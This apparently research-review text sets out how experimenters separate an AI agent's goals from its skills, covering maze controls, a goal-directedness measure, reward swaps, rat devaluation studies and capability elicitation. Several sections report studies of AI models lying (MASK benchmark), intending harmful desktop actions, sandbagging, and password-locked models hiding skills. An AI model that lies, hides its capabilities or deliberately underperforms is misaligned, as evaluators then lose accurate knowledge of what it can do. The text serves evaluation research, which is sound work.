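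Passing a control is more informative than failing it. If the agent fetches the coin once nothing else attracts it, it can fetch the coin. If it still ignores the coin, it may lack the skill, or it may not want coins. Putting something the agent does want on the ledge, as the children did with the puppets' favorite treats, would show only that the agent can reach the ledge.

An experimenter can guarantee that the target is reachable by taking test tasks from recordings, as in the software platform described in *stable-worldmodel* (2026). One moment of a recorded run becomes the starting point and a later moment becomes the goal, so a path between them must exist. The task may still be too hard for the agent being tested.

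### Two controls in the minimax-regret study

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports controls for three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In one game, the cheese was always or nearly always in the top left corner during training, but was away from the corner in the tests. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish during training, but was separated from it in the tests. In the third, a version of Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the tests had 10 keys and 3 chests.

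One control measured the mice's reward in levels where the two goals coincide. In both cheese games, the mice did well in these levels however they had been trained. This rules out general incompetence, such as being unable to navigate a maze. Some agents did fail this control in Keys and Chests, where mice trained only in levels with plenty of keys did worse when keys were scarce.

The other control measured *proxy return*, the reward the mice would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. They scored a point for reaching the corner for the first time, or for reaching the dish, in levels where the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, the researchers recorded the average number of keys a mouse was carrying. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was carrying some it couldn't use. None of these scores was used in training. Proxy return was high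 where true return was low, which rules out the explanation that the unfamiliar levels left the mice unable to act competently.

A mouse that wants cheese but recognizes it only in the corner, like the wall-dependent coin seeker, would pass both controls. The controls therefore show that the mice could navigate both kinds of level, but not that they could perceive the cheese in its new place.

In the game with the dish, the network received its surroundings as a stack of grids, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse, one for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. The cheese was always in the input, so it couldn't disappear as the red line did when the program shrank the images. But when the cheese lay on the dish, its grid was the same as the six dish grids, so a network that used only the dish grids, and therefore couldn't detect the cheese, would have done just as well.

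The researchers repeated the dish's grid to encourage the mice to rely on it. With a single dish grid, all the training methods produced mice that were fairly good at going for the cheese, even if the cheese and the dish had rarely been apart in training. Extra dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce mice that went for the dish. The number of grids didn't affect what earned a reward, so it may have changed which object the network learned to detect. Someone who favors the goal hypothesis could reply that this is how a network comes to have the dish as its goal. Removing the dish but leaving the cheese would help settle this. A mouse that then fetched the cheese could clearly detect it, so its choice of the dish in the other levels would look like a preference.

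The study also compared these mice with others trained only on levels where the goals differ. The comparison mice show how well a network of this kind can do, which is useful because some levels are impossible. In the corner game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the test levels. But the comparison mice are different agents and may have learned skills that the first group lacks.

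In a more detailed check, the researchers used 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, each with the cheese on a different square. They mapped the squares from which a mouse would collect the cheese, and found that some mice had "blind spots". A mouse that collects the cheese from all the squares around a blind spot can navigate to that part of the maze and recognize cheese there. A preference for the corner wouldn't explain why it misses that one square, so a small gap in skill seems more likely.

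### Comparing moves with the agent's own map

A control can also show that a skill was missing. Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B made bad moves on text grids because it had misread them. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's internal values, to decode how the model represented each square. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the actual grid were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often moving sensibly towards the goal in a grid it had misread.

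The share varied from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in the most maze-like ones, where poor planning may explain more of the bad moves. It also depends on the probe, which identified only about 70% of the squares correctly. Errors in the decoded map could come from the model's representation of the grid or from the probe. Some probably came from the probe, because 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid and only 82.5% on the decoded one. Some bad moves will also fit a wrong map by chance. Comparing the model's moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

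### How much of its skill a model uses

To measure how fully an agent uses its skill, Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

Here E[R_π] is the average score of the agent's policy π, and E[R_π₀] is the average score of a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ with the same relevant capabilities as the agent, so it is the score the agent would get by making full use of its skill. A GD of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A GD above 1 means the experimenters have underestimated the agent's skill.

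In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could out of two blocks. It chose from three, four or five blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. The model could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 7.5 cm block, that is 0.75 cm for one measurement and 0.25 cm for the average of nine.

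Everitt and colleagues estimated the model's skill with a separate task, in which it only had to report the height of one block. They recorded its errors and then simulated a builder that made the same errors and no others:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from a run of the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the measuring task.
3. Stack the two blocks that now appear tallest.
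4. Record the true height of the tower.

Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.1, 7.8 and 6.0 cm, and the errors are −0.2, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.1. The blocks then appear to be 8.8, 7.8, 8.1 and 6.1 cm tall. The simulated builder stacks the 9.0 and 7.8 cm blocks into a 16.8 cm tower, but the best tower would have been 17.1 cm. The average height over 10,000 such simulations estimates what the model could achieve.

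With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the two tallest come to 17 cm. Suppose that, according to the simulation, an imaginary Model A should reach 16.8 cm, but it averages 16.2 cm. Its GD is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. An imaginary Model B measures badly and should reach only 16.0 cm, but it averages 15.9 cm, so its GD is 0.9/1.0, or 0.90. Model B has the higher GD even though its towers are shorter, because it uses more of the skill it has.

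The formula also deals sensibly with agents that have no skill. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace a mouse in a maze with a stone. The stone can't move, so its behavior counts as both random and optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they grant that accounting for capability could in theory help with such cases. For the stone, the formula's denominator is zero and GD is undefined, which seems right because a helpless agent's behavior is no evidence about its goals. GD is less reliable for a nearly helpless agent. If full use of its skill would add only 0.1 cm to a random tower, an error of 0.1 cm in its average score changes its GD by 1.

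### What the block tasks found

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In the "cognitive effort" task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In "plan and execute", it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. In a combined task, it had to measure the blocks first. For each task, the researchers tested the component skills separately, such as listing the possible arrangements, and used the results to simulate a builder with those skills.

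The study covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when a task combined planning and building, which lowered their measured goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks.

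The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. There was no limit on measurements, and the model's note shows that ignorance doesn't explain that run.

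Everitt and colleagues also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the two-block tower. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measured skills suggested it could. It may have lacked a skill that the measuring task didn't test, or the encouragement may have done little to change what it was pursuing.

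A low GD doesn't identify the competing goal either. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would discourage a tenth measurement.

Newer models have replaced all eight, and the tasks may be too easy for their successors. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, objects that the measure is "mostly saturated", with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. With scores this high, the tasks can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Everitt and colleagues emphasize that most models fell short on such modest tasks. Both descriptions are accurate, but comparing current models will require harder tasks.

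### Whether separate skills add up to the whole

The main objection to the measure is that a model may have every component skill and still be unable to combine them. *GDM paper* points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. Suppose Model A finds it hard to keep track of four estimates at once, so the best it can do is 16.3 cm, not 16.8 cm. Its GD would then be 1.2/1.3, or 0.92, and most of the apparent lack of effort would be a lack of skill.

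Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can see how the parts fit together. In support of this assumption, they report that nearly all the models in the logs approached the tasks in the right way, measuring the blocks first and then considering how to stack them. But in the three tasks with two towers, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of might not be the best one.

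The researchers also checked whether the models did worse on larger tasks just because the conversations were longer. They led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the task themselves, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem. But the researchers were now choosing each next step, which may be the skill the models lacked. The stable ranking across tasks doesn't rule this out, because a general ability to coordinate steps would also produce one.

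The reply is most convincing for the missing measurements. To take another measurement, the model only has to repeat what it has just done, and Gemini 1.5 Pro knew that it should take more. The reply is less convincing for GPT-4o's trouble with planning and building, where the model had to choose its own arrangement and stick to it despite distractions and random actions.

The estimate of skill can also be too low. If Model A was careless in the measuring task as well, the simulation might predict 16.3 cm when the model could have reached 16.8, giving a GD of 0.92 instead of the true 0.67. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible for carelessness but less so for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The forum post suggests using GD to detect sandbagging, but a model that sandbagged equally on the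 short tasks would appear to be doing its best.

### When a lack of skill hides a bad intention

Limited skill can also make an agent look better than it is. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 virtual desktop tasks that a careful assistant would question or refuse. One task was to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contained a death threat. Another was to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. A language model read the record of each episode and judged separately whether the agent intended the undesirable action and whether it completed the action.

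| Model | Intended the action | Completed it | Completed, as a share of intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

Judged only by completed actions, the two small models would have seemed the safest of these four. They intended the action about as often as GPT-5 did, but usually failed to carry it out. Even a perfectly skilled agent wouldn't have completed every action, since nearly half of the tasks with contradictory or infeasible goals were impossible.

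An action can be "intended" in this sense without the agent understanding the harm. An agent that posts the threat may not have considered what the text says, which would be a failure of perception or knowledge. Shayegani and colleagues say that the agent would refuse if the same words were in the user's instruction. That is a positive control for knowledge, because it shows that the model can recognize a threat and knows not to post it. The remaining explanation is that the agent attends less to text it copies from a file. Asking it to describe the file before posting would test this.

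### Establishing what a model believes before calling it a liar

A model that makes a false statement may be lying, or it may not know the truth. A test that only compares its answers with the facts can't distinguish the two, and it makes better-informed models look more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore find out what the model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For most of them, the procedure is as follows:

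1. Give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with another objective, and record its statement, S.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way to find its belief, B. If the question has only two possible answers, add two indirect questions.
3. If the answers are inconsistent, or the model doesn't know, record that it has no belief.
4. Compare S with B to judge honesty, and B with the truth to judge accuracy.

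A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest. The neutral questions are a positive control that checks whether the model knows the truth, and a false statement counts as a lie only if the model has passed this check. The researchers left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence because these could change what the model believes.

They tested 30 models, all of which are now well behind the best. The leading models of the time lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

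The second correlation may exaggerate the effect of size, because a model can lie only about things it has beliefs about, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose one model has beliefs about 50% of the facts and another about 90%, and each lies about 40% of the facts it has beliefs about. The first would lie in 20% of the examples and the second in 36%, although they are equally dishonest. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples in which the model has a belief removes the difference, and Ren and colleagues did this in some of their further analyses.

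The neutral questions don't rule out one skill explanation, that a model might know a fact when asked directly but fail to recall it while writing in a role. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterward, outside the role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This doesn't rule out poor recall either, because a model that forgot the fact while writing could remember it when questioned and then admit its statement was false.

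One of the benchmark's six types of example provides a better check. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt in these examples privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. The model doesn't have to recall anything, so the neutral questions are unnecessary, though it could still overlook a fact in the prompt. Ren and colleagues found that no single type of example accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. If poor recall were the main cause, lies should have been much rarer when the facts were in the prompt.

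## Why changing the reward after training shows nothing about a fixed policy

The tests so far changed an agent's surroundings or its instructions. Changing only the reward and checking whether behavior follows can't work with most trained agents, because they have no way to detect that the reward has changed. An example of such a test would be rewarding the CoinRun agent for reaching the end wall instead of the coin.

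### The argument in steps

1. A frozen policy chooses each action from what the agent observes and whatever it remembers from earlier in the episode.
2. The rules of the environment then determine what happens next.
3. The reward function scores the result. The training algorithm used those scores to adjust the weights, but after training nothing passes them on to the agent.
4. Two test environments that differ only in their reward functions therefore give the agent the same observations, and it behaves the same way in both.

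To write this as an equation, let τ be a trajectory with situations s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, and let hₜ be everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. The probability of the trajectory is

p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting situation, π is the policy, and P gives the probability of each next situation under the environment's rules. The reward function R appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so for any two reward functions

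p(τ; R₁) = p(τ; R₂)

Only the average score, Σ p(τ) R(τ), depends on R.

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with a door at each end. In training, the left door was worth 1 point and the right door was worth nothing, and the trained agent goes left in 95% of episodes. The experimenter then freezes the policy and swaps the points. The doors look the same, so the agent still goes left 95% of the time, and its average score falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

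An agent that wants the left door and an agent that cares only about points would both go left, the second because the points used to be there. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, so the scores don't distinguish them. Running new episodes is also unnecessary, because rescoring the old recordings with the new reward function would give the same average, apart from chance.

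Rescoring can still be useful for describing behavior. In the minimax-regret study, for example, the proxy return showed how often the mice went to the corner, but not what they would have done if they had known the corner gave reward.

### When the change alters something else

If a frozen agent behaves differently after a change of reward, and chance can't explain it, then something else must have changed too, such as when the episode ends. In the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used, reaching the coin ends the episode. Suppose an experimenter moves the 10 points to the end wall and also lets the episode continue past the coin. The agent now touches the coin and runs on to the wall, as though it had found out where the points are. But it might have run on before if the episode hadn't stopped. To check, the experimenter can let the episode continue but leave the points on the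 coin.

Another possibility is that the agent can see the reward. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man that displays the score on screen. They changed the displayed score but not the points the game awarded. In separate tests, they held the number fixed, counted it down from 3,000, kept resetting it to zero, or kept replacing it with a random number. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early.

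Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to look up its next move from the score, which could work because Amidar is deterministic. It would therefore be odd to explain those deaths by the agent's goals. Doubling the points in such a game would also double the score on the screen, and the agent might die for the same reason. An experimenter can avoid this problem by displaying the score that the old reward would have produced.

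### Making a rat's food unpleasant

Psychologists do learn a lot by changing the value of a reward after training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give some of the rats an aversion to the lever food and the rest an aversion to the other food.

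The rats then took an *extinction test*, in which they could press the lever but received no food. The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the control rats had an aversion too. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it is sensitive to such a change in its outcome, and a *habit* if it isn't.

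*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* explains that the experimenter withholds the food so that the rats have to rely on memory. If pressing delivered the food, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing in the extinction test despite their aversion to the food. They visited the food tray less than rats without the aversion, which served as a positive control because it showed that the aversion had taken hold even though the pressing hadn't changed. Once pressing delivered the food again, the averse rats that had received saline instead of a drug pressed less.

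Continued pressing therefore doesn't show that a rat still wants the food, and whether the rat keeps pressing can depend on details of its training. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats on two levers that paid out different foods. For one group, a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, and for the other, every 90 seconds. After the researchers made one of the foods unpleasant, the 90-second group pressed less for it and the 15-second group didn't. But the 15-second group had earned about 1,400 rewards in training, compared with 470 for the other group. When the researchers reversed those totals in a second experiment, both groups pressed less.

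### Where the rat keeps the new value

The test works because the illness changes the rat. The rat remembers what the food is worth and can update that memory without more practice at the lever. When it next sees the lever, it combines the new value with its older knowledge that pressing produces that food.

Researchers dispute how the new value gets into memory. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review earlier experiments in which rats became ill after earning a sugar solution. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test, as if they had to discover that they now disliked it. Rescorla, however, found a drop in responding without the second taste.

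Balleine and colleagues propose that both results are right, but for different actions. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did the second action less but the first as much as before. In another experiment, letting them taste the sugar again reduced the first action as well. A rat can cut back on one action that leads to a food and keep doing another, so testing a single action may miss the change.

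Researchers have also traced the value to particular parts of the brain. Malvaez et al. (2019) found that one pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala is needed to encode a food's positive value, and a separate one is needed to retrieve it. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* suggests that the insular cortex stores the value. After rats with damage there eat their fill of a food, the devaluation has no effect in extinction tests, where no food is delivered, but it still has an effect when the test delivers the food.

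An ordinary frozen policy can't update in this way. Its network might represent the coin's worth, but while the weights are fixed, no experience can make a lasting change to that representation. The critic's value estimates are no substitute, because the finished policy doesn't use them. Changing the reward function also doesn't give the agent any relevant experience. It is like poisoning a rat's pellets in the storeroom and then testing the rat before it has tasted one.

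### Agents that receive their reward as an input

The invariance argument doesn't apply if information about the new reward reaches the agent. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built agents that receive such information, using recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The task was a two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses between two options on each trial, and each option gives a reward with a probability that is fixed within an episode. Each episode had 100 trials and a new pair of probabilities. Before each trial, the network received its previous action, the reward for that action and the trial number.

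After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for the problem, though more than the optimal strategy. When they removed only the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance on every bandit task. The invariance argument predicts this result, because without that input the network has no information about which option yields the most reward.

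*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) describes a frozen network that also adjusted how fast it learned. It responded more quickly to recent rewards when payoffs fluctuated than when they were stable. Its weights couldn't change, so this learning took place in the network's activity.

If an agent like this switches options after the rewards swap, it can detect the change and uses the reward signal to choose. If it doesn't switch, it may not be pursuing that signal, or it may be unable to learn from the new pattern. For example, a network trained only on bandits where one option is good whenever the other is bad may take a poor result from one option as a sign that the other gives a high reward. It could do badly when both options are poor, even if it is trying to get as much reward as possible.

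Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so its failure to respond to penalties was informative. The CoinRun agent did not receive its rewards, so it could not have responded to a change in them.

### Language models that see scores or payoffs

A language model with fixed weights can still receive information about rewards in its prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a task repeatedly, showing them their earlier attempts and the numerical reward for each. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. The models improved as the record of attempts and rewards grew, and did worse without the rewards. The researchers conclude that language models can maximize a reward signal without changing their weights.

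Kwon, Koh and colleagues dispute this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They kept the earlier attempts but flipped, randomized or removed the scores. Flipping made the best attempts appear to be the worst. In every case, Qwen-3.5-9B still did better than it did without the earlier attempts. On the two sets of programming problems, it did only slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones.

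They then showed six models five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems, giving 360 model-problem pairs. True scores helped and beat both flipped and random scores in only 14 pairs. In another 133, true scores helped, but flipped or random scores did at least as well. The remaining 213 showed no improvement, so they are weak evidence about whether the models use scores. Ties counted against true scores, so the 133 would include any problem that a model solved only after seeing earlier attempts, regardless of the scores attached to them.

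Flipped scores are useful for telling goals apart. They should have led a model that wanted high scores, and believed the ones it saw, to write worse code, while a model that wanted to write correct code, and could judge code for itself, should have ignored them. The results look more like the second model, but Kwon and colleagues instead explain them by suggesting that the models mostly imitate earlier attempts regardless of score. In support of this, they found that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones.

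A lack of skill could also explain the results. It is hard to work out from a few examples what earns a high score, and the models in this study, up to GPT-5-mini, are well behind the best. To test this, an experimenter could reward something arbitrary, such as short variable names, and state the rule in one version of the prompt but not in another. A model that follows the rule only when the prompt states it probably has trouble inferring it.

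Stating the payoffs in the prompt makes the skill explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the model had points as a goal before reading the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues told their models how many points each option was worth and instructed them to maximize their points. A model that changes its choice when the payoffs change has understood them and is following that instruction.

### Agents that plan with a replaceable reward model

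Some agents choose by planning. They predict where each action would lead, score the predicted outcomes with an internal *reward model*, and take the action with the best score. In the corridor, such an agent predicts that going left leads through the left door and going right leads through the right one. Its reward model gives 1 to the left door and 0 to the right. If the experimenter replaces that model with one that reverses the scores, the agent can go right on its first attempt afterward. This is the closest parallel to the rat, because the new value is inside the agent and separate from its predictions about where each action leads.

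The experimenter installed the new goal, so the switch doesn't reveal a hidden one. It does show that the agent's predictions and search are good enough to reach the new target. If the agent fails even with the intended reward model installed, its predictions or search are probably at fault.

The experimenter has to replace the agent's own reward model, since changing only the official scoring rule would again have no effect. Even after this swap, the agent may keep favoring the left door. Many planners save time by using a trained network to suggest promising actions or to estimate what happens beyond the end of a short search, and that network learned under the old reward.

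### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

The invariance argument concerns what a frozen agent can find out. Turner (2022) separately argues, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that care primarily about reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

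In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to do the same thing in similar situations. At those moments, its network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. Later the robot learns what the button does, but it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. If it pressed the button, it would be training itself to press buttons instead of clearing trash, so a robot that wants the trash cleared has a reason not to press it.

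Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

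The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan. The CoinRun agent learned by such a method. An agent that plans with a reward model, however, does choose actions by their predicted reward.

The most serious objection concerns language models. Turner's argument depends on the agent not thinking about reward when the reward arrives. A language model has already read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so while writing an answer it may be thinking about how the answer will be scored. Training could then reinforce those thoughts. This is more likely when training covers many kinds of task, because a high score may be one of the few things the tasks have in common. Turner grants that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward, and says that the essay doesn't analyze pretrained language models. The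 objection greatly weakens the case that language models won't seek reward, though it doesn't prove that they will.

Swapping the rewards of a frozen agent can't settle this disagreement. An agent that cared only about reward would still go through the left door if it didn't know about the swap. Turner's definition suggests a better test, in which the agent knows that one option completes the task without reward and the other gives reward without completing the task.

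### Letting the agent learn from the new reward

The experimenter could instead unfreeze the policy and continue training it under the new reward. The agent in the corridor would probably learn to go right. But this could happen whether it started with the goal of reaching the left door, the goal of getting points, or only a habit of turning left, because in each case the training algorithm makes the rewarded action more likely.

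*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change over repeated trials will start choosing left, but a mouse with a fixed rule will keep choosing right.

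Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. The definition is stricter than many people would want. The frozen CoinRun agent doesn't meet it, yet we can still predict what the agent does in new levels by assuming that it is trying to go right.

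The speed of relearning isn't a simple measure of the old goal either. An agent that goes right in 5% of episodes will take 20 episodes on average to discover the new reward, while one that goes right in 0.1% will take 1,000. The second agent's goal of reaching the left door need not be any stronger than the first's.

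## Retraining briefly to see whether a skill was already there

Brief retraining can help show what an agent could already do, but it is a poor way to find out what the agent wanted. Suppose an agent never fetches coins from ledges, but does so reliably after 100 demonstrations. If an agent that starts without the skill needs 20,000 demonstrations to do as well, the first agent probably had most of the skill already and wasn't using it.

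### Choosing a comparison agent

Needing only 100 demonstrations is weak evidence on its own that the agent already had the skill, because some skills can be learned quickly from scratch. The experimenter needs a comparison agent that certainly lacks the skill but otherwise resembles the agent under test. For the CoinRun agent, this could be a second network trained for just as long in the same levels, but with no coins and with points for reaching the end wall. It would learn to run, jump and avoid monsters without ever seeing a coin.

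The test then has four steps:

1. Check that both agents ignore coins on ledges.
2. Train both on the same demonstrations of coins being fetched from ledges, with the same training settings.
3. Stop at several points chosen in advance, freeze a copy of each agent and test it in new levels.
4. Repeat with several random seeds.

Demonstrations are better than rewards here, because the two agents may differ in how soon they discover a reward by accident.

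These made-up results show the share of ledge coins each agent collects. The last column is for a network with random initial weights.

| Demonstrations | Agent under test | Comparison agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 35% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 200,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The comparison agent needs 200 times as many demonstrations as the agent under test to reach 70%. Both agents could already run and jump, so the most likely reason for the gap is that the agent under test could already recognize a coin. The agent under test has a larger lead over the untrained network, but that lead is less informative because the untrained network also has to learn to play the game. An experimenter who tested the agents only after 200,000 demonstrations would see no difference. If the comparison agent had also reached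 70% after 100 demonstrations, the result would show only that the skill is easy to teach.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used this design on small language models that write stories. Six models learned to write plot twists and then had further training meant to stop them from doing so. A comparison model had never trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. At the start of this retraining, two of the six wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the comparison model. After 30 steps, these two had reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model had reached 31%. After 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up, with twists in 81% of its stories, compared with 75% and 81% for the other two.

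Almost all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. If so, the leads of these two models after 30 steps could easily be due to chance. But all six models were ahead of the comparison model at that point, and their prediction error on such stories soon fell lower than the comparison model's ever did.

*Unlearning* methods, which train a model to stop using a skill or a set of facts, allow an even closer comparison. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained to stop using Korean, or multiplication and division, relearned them quickly. A fresh network trained to imitate such a model also behaved as if it lacked the skill, but relearned it much more slowly. Relearning speed therefore distinguished models that had behaved alike before retraining.

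### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of examples is a crude measure, because one example can be much more informative than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much useful information a model takes in during training:

EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's error on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average error on new examples. Both can be expressed in bits. In a made-up example, suppose two models start with an error of 2 bits per answer and end with 0.5. If the first model's error drops after 10 examples and the second's after 1,000, the first has taken in 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits and the second 1,500. The first model probably had most of the skill already.

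*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the information differently, by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, which seems too little for a complex new skill.

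However, part of such a gap can come from format. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model quickly learns how to lay out its answers, and that this early improvement is easy to mistake for a skill. A model that had been giving correct answers in the wrong form would then appear to have learned the subject from one example. Scoring answers regardless of their form reduces this problem.

### Models that need a password

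Researchers can check the method on models whose skills they have hidden themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then retrained the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. Performance with the password served as a positive control, since it showed what the models could do.

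The main experiments used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to critique, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorize.

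Demonstrations from one domain often unlocked skills in others. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, models did as well in the other areas as if they had trained on all of them. Retraining could also unlock skills locked with a different password. Such transfer is good evidence that the demonstrations did not teach the skill, especially when the two domains have little in common.

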